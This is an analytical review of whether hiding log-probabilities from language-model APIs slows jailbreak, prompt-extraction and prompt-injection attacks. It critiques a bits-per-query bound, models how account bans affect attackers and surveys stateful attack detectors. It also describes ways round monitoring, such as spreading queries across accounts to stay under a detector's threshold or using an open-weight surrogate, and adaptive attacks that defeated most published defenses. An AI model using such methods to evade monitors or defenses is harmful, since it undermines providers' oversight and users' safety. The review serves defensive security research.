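*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside a model. An auditor who sees only outputs can't test every possible input and has to guess which inputs matter. The auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With full access, an auditor can run gradient attacks, inspect the model's internal states and fine-tune it to reveal dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show.

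*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output-only audits as the minimum because they test the system as it would behave in practice, work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers differ less than their titles suggest, because both accept that some audits need deeper access. Neither specifies which audits do, so a regulator would have to decide case by case.

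The argument for full access only partly supports giving auditors log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows, and moving from outputs to probabilities adds only attacks guided by those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' text-only search has since matched or beaten such an attack on four models. The stronger reasons to give auditors log-probabilities are that they can then efficiently measure rare events, memorized text and changes to a model.

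A provider could withhold log-probabilities from ordinary customers but provide them to vetted researchers. OpenAI currently returns no log-probabilities for some models, including GPT-6 Astra, so this would let outsiders make measurements that an ordinary account doesn't allow. A cap on queries would do little to prevent misuse, because an auditor testing a model's resistance to jailbreaks runs the same kind of search as an attacker. The provider would have to rely more on knowing who the researchers are, logging their queries and agreeing with them on what they may publish.

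The provider could also limit which log-probabilities vetted users receive. Complete vectors for enough prompts would reveal the model's final layer, but Park and colleagues need values for only about 100 chosen tokens. Those values could expose at most the corresponding rows, a tiny fraction of the layer. An attacker could still use them very effectively to score prompts in a jailbreak search, so the provider would depend on vetting to prevent jailbreaks.

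Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for access that goes beyond log-probabilities. An API can let auditors run almost any analysis on a model without letting them copy its parameters. Auditors can also work at a secure site, under legal duties like those in other industries that use outside audits.

Early programs offered much less access. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that had access to more than the model's outputs and some documentation. They said this was also true of OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, which recruits outside experts to test the company's models. Researchers have sometimes negotiated more access for a single project, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI.

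One way to interpret "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is to use Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access. An evaluator who receives only text has the lowest level, and a developer would have to judge whether that is enough for the risk in question.

Auditors with vetted access may also miss unannounced changes, because the provider knows which accounts are theirs and could keep serving them the original model while giving customers a different one. An auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts from an ordinary account, but if that account returns only text, the comparison costs as much as the text-only tests that log-probabilities were supposed to replace.

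## Whether a higher query cost protects a deployed model

Withholding log-probabilities is worth those losses to developers and auditors only if it makes attacks much harder. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, NeurIPS 2025) gives the most precise estimate of the difference. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information in each reply. In their tests, attacks took about a thousand queries with only text, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with the model's reasoning.

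### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write $Z$ for everything the attacker sees in response to a query and $T$ for the fact they want to learn. The mutual information in bits is

$$I(Z;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all combinations of reply and fact. If the two are unrelated, the fraction always equals 1 and the mutual information is zero. If $T$ is the answer to a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely and the reply always reveals the right one, it is 1 bit. A reply that points to the right answer 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that does so 60% of the time provides only 0.03.

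The paper's main claim is that an attacker who accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is 6.64, so the attacker would need at least 13 queries at 0.53 bits each or 229 at 0.03 bits. Doubling the information halves the number of queries. A provider could use such a formula to set a rate limit, by measuring how much its API reveals and allowing fewer queries than an attack would need.

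The researchers tested the formula on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to jailbreak a model, extract its system prompt, or recover text the researchers had trained it to forget. Two of the attack methods, PAIR and a version of GCG, adapted to the model's replies. A third only paraphrased the request until it worked. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries and received text alone, text with logits, text with reasoning, or all three.

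To estimate the mutual information, the researchers trained a network to tell real pairs of replies and outcomes from mismatched ones. They plotted the number of queries against the information per query on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means the two are inversely proportional. The adaptive attacks had average slopes between −1.03 and −0.97, depending on the model. The paraphrasing attack, which ignores feedback, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

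The paper is less consistent about the size of the effect. The abstract gives figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen queries. In the results section, revealing both logits and reasoning reduces the number of queries roughly tenfold. In the conclusion, revealing either one adds about 0.5 bits per query and cuts the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information gained per query, an extra 0.5 bits produces a tenfold drop only when the text alone provides about 0.06 bits.

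Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 or restricting the models to their most likely tokens made attacks take more queries. A provider could therefore slow some attacks by limiting these settings as well as withholding log-probabilities, although this would be a drawback for developers who want varied replies.

### Problems with the formula

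The proof treats $T$ as a fixed unknown and each reply as further evidence about it. This fits system prompt extraction, because the system prompt stays the same throughout the attack. In a jailbreak, however, success depends on the prompt the attacker sends, and the attacker may learn with certainty that one prompt fails without knowing which prompt would work. The main text of the paper's October 2025 version treats success as a new random outcome at each query, while the appendix treats it as fixed throughout the attack.

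The formula doesn't give a true minimum even for a fixed yes-or-no fact. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the information available. If both answers are equally likely, the inequality gives

$$N \ge \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

where $I$ is the most information a single query can provide and $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the chance of error is $\varepsilon$. The numerator can't exceed 1, because a yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit. The proof then shows that the remaining uncertainty is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and concludes that the attacker must have gathered at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. That conclusion doesn't follow.

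Simple examples contradict the formula. If every reply reveals the answer, one query is enough, but the formula gives seven for a 1% chance of error. If each reply is independently right 90% of the time, the formula gives 13, but an attacker who asked five times and took the majority answer would be wrong only 0.9% of the time.

Another theorem in the paper covers an attacker who keeps querying until the evidence is strong enough. It gives a sufficient number of queries, not a minimum. That number depends on the KL divergence between the replies expected under each answer, which the paper treats as equal to the mutual information to within a factor of two. In the 90% example, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits, nearly five times the mutual information. The number of queries does grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the attacker takes repeated noisy readings of the same fact, but dividing $\log(1/\varepsilon)$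 by the mutual information gives the wrong number.

The bound does hold for long secrets. A system prompt of 50 tokens, each with 1,000 equally likely values, contains about 498 bits of information. Recovering it with a 1% chance of error requires at least 492 bits. Here the length of the secret determines the number of queries, and the acceptable error rate hardly matters.

A jailbreak is better described as a search for a prompt that works. Suppose exactly one of a million candidates works. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded would need about half a million attempts on average. If each reply instead ruled out half of the remaining candidates, the attacker would need 20 queries. Log-probabilities don't divide the candidates so neatly, but the example shows why richer feedback can save an attacker many queries. The saving depends on the search method, so there is no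 reason to expect the same ratio for every attack.

### What the experiments measured

The near-perfect slopes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Kaneko and Baldwin define success as a fixed function of the reply, and in the jailbreak tests a classifier decided whether the reply was harmful. The complete reply therefore determines the outcome, so logits can't add information about it. The mutual information then equals the uncertainty about whether a query will succeed.

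This uncertainty is 0.011 bits for an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 queries and 0.081 bits for one that succeeds once in 100. The second attack needs a tenth as many queries and has seven times as much mutual information, whatever makes it more effective. The relationship in the plots may largely reflect the fact that more effective attacks need fewer queries.

The version of GCG in these experiments did not use gradients. At each position in a suffix, it tested candidate tokens and kept the one that most favored a list of compliant tokens over a list of refusing ones. It read the likelihoods of those tokens directly when logits were available and estimated them by sampling replies when they were not. This made it possible to run the attack on a closed model, but it also means that part of the measured gap comes from the extra queries needed to estimate likelihoods that an attacker with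 logits could read directly. The original GCG would need far more than the 2,000 queries allowed here.

Other text-only attacks don't rebuild the likelihoods. The comparison method that Zhang and colleagues tested needed fewer than 80 queries on average for every jailbreak target, so an attack without log-probabilities doesn't always take a thousand queries. The two papers count queries and judge success differently, but the gap is large enough to show that the attacker's method can matter as much as the API's feedback.

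The results for visible reasoning also apply to a narrower case than the abstract suggests. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to think step by step. The resulting reasoning was ordinary text that any user could request, unlike the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's newer models. GPT-4o mini was the only target whose weights were not public, although the paper describes DeepSeek-R1 as closed too. The experiments make it credible that logits speed up some attacks, but they don't establish how much a provider of a current closed model gains by withholding them.

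### When extra queries matter

If nobody monitors the API, extra queries only add expense and time. At the GPT-4.1 prices given earlier, 100 queries with 500-token prompts and one output token each cost about 15 cents. A text-only attack might need 1,000 queries with 100-token replies, which would cost about $2.70. At one query per second, it would take 17 minutes instead of less than two. That difference would deter few people who want a harmful answer.

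The difference matters more if every query carries a risk of losing the account. With a probability $q$ of a ban on each query, independent of the others, the chance of completing $N$ queries without a ban is

$$(1-q)^N$$

The table uses the approximate query counts from Kaneko and Baldwin, with 30 for a few dozen.

| Queries | Chance of no ban at 1% per query | Average number of bans at 1% per query | Chance of no ban at 0.01% per query |
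|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.3 | 99.7% |

At a 1% risk of detection per query, an attacker with a single account would almost never complete 1,000 queries but would usually complete 30. At 0.01%, the attacker would probably complete either search. Withholding log-probabilities therefore helps much more when the provider is good at noticing attacks.

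After a ban, an attacker can continue the search from a new account, because the search program keeps its best prompt on the attacker's computer. The third column shows how many accounts an attacker would lose on average if they always did this. At $10 for each replacement account, the 900 extra queries would add about $90 in account costs, compared with less than $3 in API charges. The protection then depends on how hard it is to open an account, and a provider that verifies customers' identities can make the cost much higher.

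The model also assigns the same risk to every query. In practice, the risk should rise as a suspicious pattern builds up, so the table may overstate the risk of a short search and understate the risk of a long one.

### Detecting a search in progress

Much of the research on detecting such patterns concerns image classifiers. A typical attack makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it, which requires thousands of nearly identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed saving each user's queries and checking whether a new picture is unusually similar to earlier ones. The detector represents each picture as a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike have similar lists. It measures the average distance from the new picture's list to the 50 closest lists in the user's history. If that average is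 too small, the provider can ban the user.

The researchers tested two attacks that saw only the classifier's label. Both eventually succeeded every time, but with many detections along the way.

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks triggered a detection about once every 51 queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that this is the maximum rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for each detection. If every detection led to a ban, an attacker would lose hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture.

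At that maximum rate, a search of 1,000 queries would trigger 19 detections, a search of 100 would trigger one, and a search of 30 would trigger none. Making attacks longer is therefore especially useful to a provider with this kind of detector. An attacker who knew the rule could avoid detection by making only 50 queries with each account. A search of 1,000 queries would then take 20 accounts, about as many as if the attacker had used each account until it was banned, but the provider would receive no warning unless it compared queries across accounts.

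Monitoring can also flag legitimate users by mistake. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. At that 0.1% rate, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary queries would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms were independent. A provider that banned people after a single alarm would lose many heavy users, so it would probably need to collect more evidence or have a person review the account first.

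False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for language models, because developers often send thousands of prompts built from the same template. A company that classifies news headlines, for example, may change only the headline between prompts. This traffic can look more repetitive than an attack in which another model rewrites the whole prompt. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries to classifiers can also be unexpectedly similar, and that comparing queries in pairs is vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

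Later image detectors improved on the 2019 design, but attackers found ways around them. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the earlier detector caught only a small share of attack queries, so an attacker with many accounts could persist. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced some attacks' success rates to as low as 0%. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that such detectors could not yet be relied on for security, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that attacks on features in an image's frequency domain can evade Blacklight. Its own method also looks for patterns over time in the classifier's answers.

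Refusals can help a language-model provider detect attackers. An attacker running a random search may receive hundreds of refusals for slight variations on the same request, while a developer with a repetitive template normally receives few. The attacker can change the wording more easily than the subject, since they still want an answer to the same question. However, safety researchers and content moderators also send many requests that a model refuses, so the provider would have to distinguish them from attackers.

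Withholding scores may make detection both easier and more useful. Chen and colleagues designed their detector for a classifier that returns only a label, and they report some evidence that a classifier that also returns scores is harder to protect. Their detector can't detect an attack prepared entirely on another model, so an attacker who uses an open-weight surrogate can avoid this kind of monitoring, however many queries a direct attack would take.

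The provider can also respond to a suspected search by strengthening the defense instead of banning the account. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tested a defense that keeps learning during an attack. At each step, the model's replies were compared with a refusal and a harmful answer. As the attack progressed, the replies stayed closer to the refusal under this defense but moved away from it under an existing defense called Prompt Restoration. If that result held for other attacks, a longer search would give both the attacker and the defender more to learn from.

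### Hiding a score without fixing the weakness

The history of image classifiers also gives a reason not to rely on secrecy. Some defenses kept attackers from computing useful gradients, which researchers call gradient masking. The classifiers still mislabeled altered pictures, and attackers only needed another way to find those pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes attacks that circumvented such defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several papers that broke published defenses with variants of known, simple attacks.

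Hiding the classifier's scores did not remove the weakness either. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts with a picture that already has the label the attacker wants. It gradually makes the picture look more like the original while keeping that label. At each step, the attacker only needs to know whether the label has changed.

The version of NES that Chen and colleagues tested recovers the missing scores by submitting 50 slightly different copies of a picture and counting how many receive the desired label. It does this for four nearby pictures before each step, which takes 200 queries. An attacker who sees only text does the same when counting compliant replies.

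Withholding log-probabilities is only partly comparable to gradient masking. Gradient masking misled researchers because they took it as evidence that a classifier was robust, whereas a provider can withhold log-probabilities without claiming that its model is robust. The label-only attacks also took thousands of queries, so hiding the scores probably forced attackers to make more queries, even though it left the classifier just as vulnerable.

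Nasr and colleagues measured the value of keeping a different secret, the use of a defense against prompt injection called MELON. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with a hidden substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as coming from instructions hidden in the data. An automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defense and 76% of the time with no knowledge of it, so secrecy prevented some attacks but not most.

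### Raising costs as a security goal

Defenders can reply that most security measures only make attacks harder. A measure can be worthwhile if it deters people with little time or skill, gives the provider longer to notice an attack, or makes another product a more attractive target. But it needs to be combined with other defenses. An attack that takes a thousand queries gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it than one that takes thirty, but the higher number does not by itself stop a patient attacker.

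The effort an attack takes can be a useful measure of security even when every defense fails. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes tests of leading models since November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the institute could bypass the protections of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A success rate alone would not have shown this improvement.

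Several hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for most users but a small one for a well-funded group. If the person who finds a universal jailbreak publishes it, others can use it without repeating that work. A search that takes 1,000 queries averages one query per user if 1,000 people use the result. The provider can limit the damage by finding and blocking the published method quickly, which depends on monitoring rather than on what the API returns. In a February 2026 post, the institute also announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may not remain a reliable measure of how hard they are to find.

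Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They accept that a defense can be secure because of the amount of computation an attack requires, as in cryptography, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defense that fails after a day on a cluster of commercial processors doesn't qualify. Making an attacker send ten times as many queries falls far short of this standard.

These positions address different questions. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defense can withstand a determined attacker, while a provider also has to consider how many less determined attackers it can stop. Withholding log-probabilities can help stop those less determined attackers. But a provider that tests its model with text-only access may see few successful attacks and wrongly conclude that the model itself is resistant.

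### Testing with more access than the public has

A provider can avoid that mistake by withholding log-probabilities from the public and giving them to its own testers. If the model doesn't reason first, the testers can detect a small chance of compliance that would rarely show up in text. They can also see whether a new version is more likely to comply, even if both versions refuse in every sample.

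Nasr and colleagues show how much the strength of a test can change the result. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Those tests had used fixed collections of attacks, or general methods that ignored the defense. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, used much more computing power, and checked every successful attack by hand.

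The table gives the results for 11 of the defenses. The researchers tested each one with a different procedure, so the rates don't show which defense is best.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasizes the user's instructions | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful replies | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
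| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, checks whether some text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The researchers' attack got past the check and made the model do a different task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

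The contrast is clearest for MetaSecAlign, against which attackers succeeded 2% of the time with a fixed set of attacks and 96% with an adaptive search. Circuit Breakers limited the JULI attack when it used a simulated API, but an attack that learned from repeated attempts succeeded on every request. A defense that does well against one method with restricted access can therefore fail completely against another.

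In their search against separate detectors, the researchers gave the attack program the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. A provider that hides this score from customers can still run the same test internally. If the search succeeds, the provider learns that the detector has a weakness that someone without the score might find more slowly.

More access to a model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time, despite having limited information and feedback. A test that gives an automated attack log-probabilities but includes no skilled human attackers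 could therefore still make a model look safer than it is.

The researchers recommend telling human testers about every defense in the system. The same reasoning supports giving testers log-probabilities. They can choose not to use them, but without access they can't determine how much of the model's resistance depends on keeping log-probabilities secret.

A provider can learn more by running the tests at each level of access and comparing the results. If searches with and without log-probabilities succeed equally often, as Zhang and colleagues' did on Llama-3.1-8B, withholding log-probabilities does little to prevent jailbreaks. If only the search with log-probabilities succeeds, withholding them is a meaningful barrier for now, and the provider should treat any new way of obtaining them as a security problem, whether it is a feature such as fine-tuning loss or a reseller that returns log-probabilities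 for the same model.

Outside evaluators can make the same comparison if the developer gives them access. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the AI Security Institute, describes the speaker's work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers to find attacks and help fix them. The speaker also says that outsiders have trouble following progress on jailbreaks because system cards, academic papers and social media posts give conflicting evidence. Some of that confusion would disappear if developers and researchers published every success rate with the testers' level of access, their query limit, and whether they could adapt to the defenses.

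Even a thorough test can't prove that a model is secure. Nasr and colleagues describe the aim of testing as trying as hard as possible to break a defense and failing. If testers with access to log-probabilities tried 100 representative requests and none succeeded, the true success rate of the same attack could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and a better attack could succeed more often.
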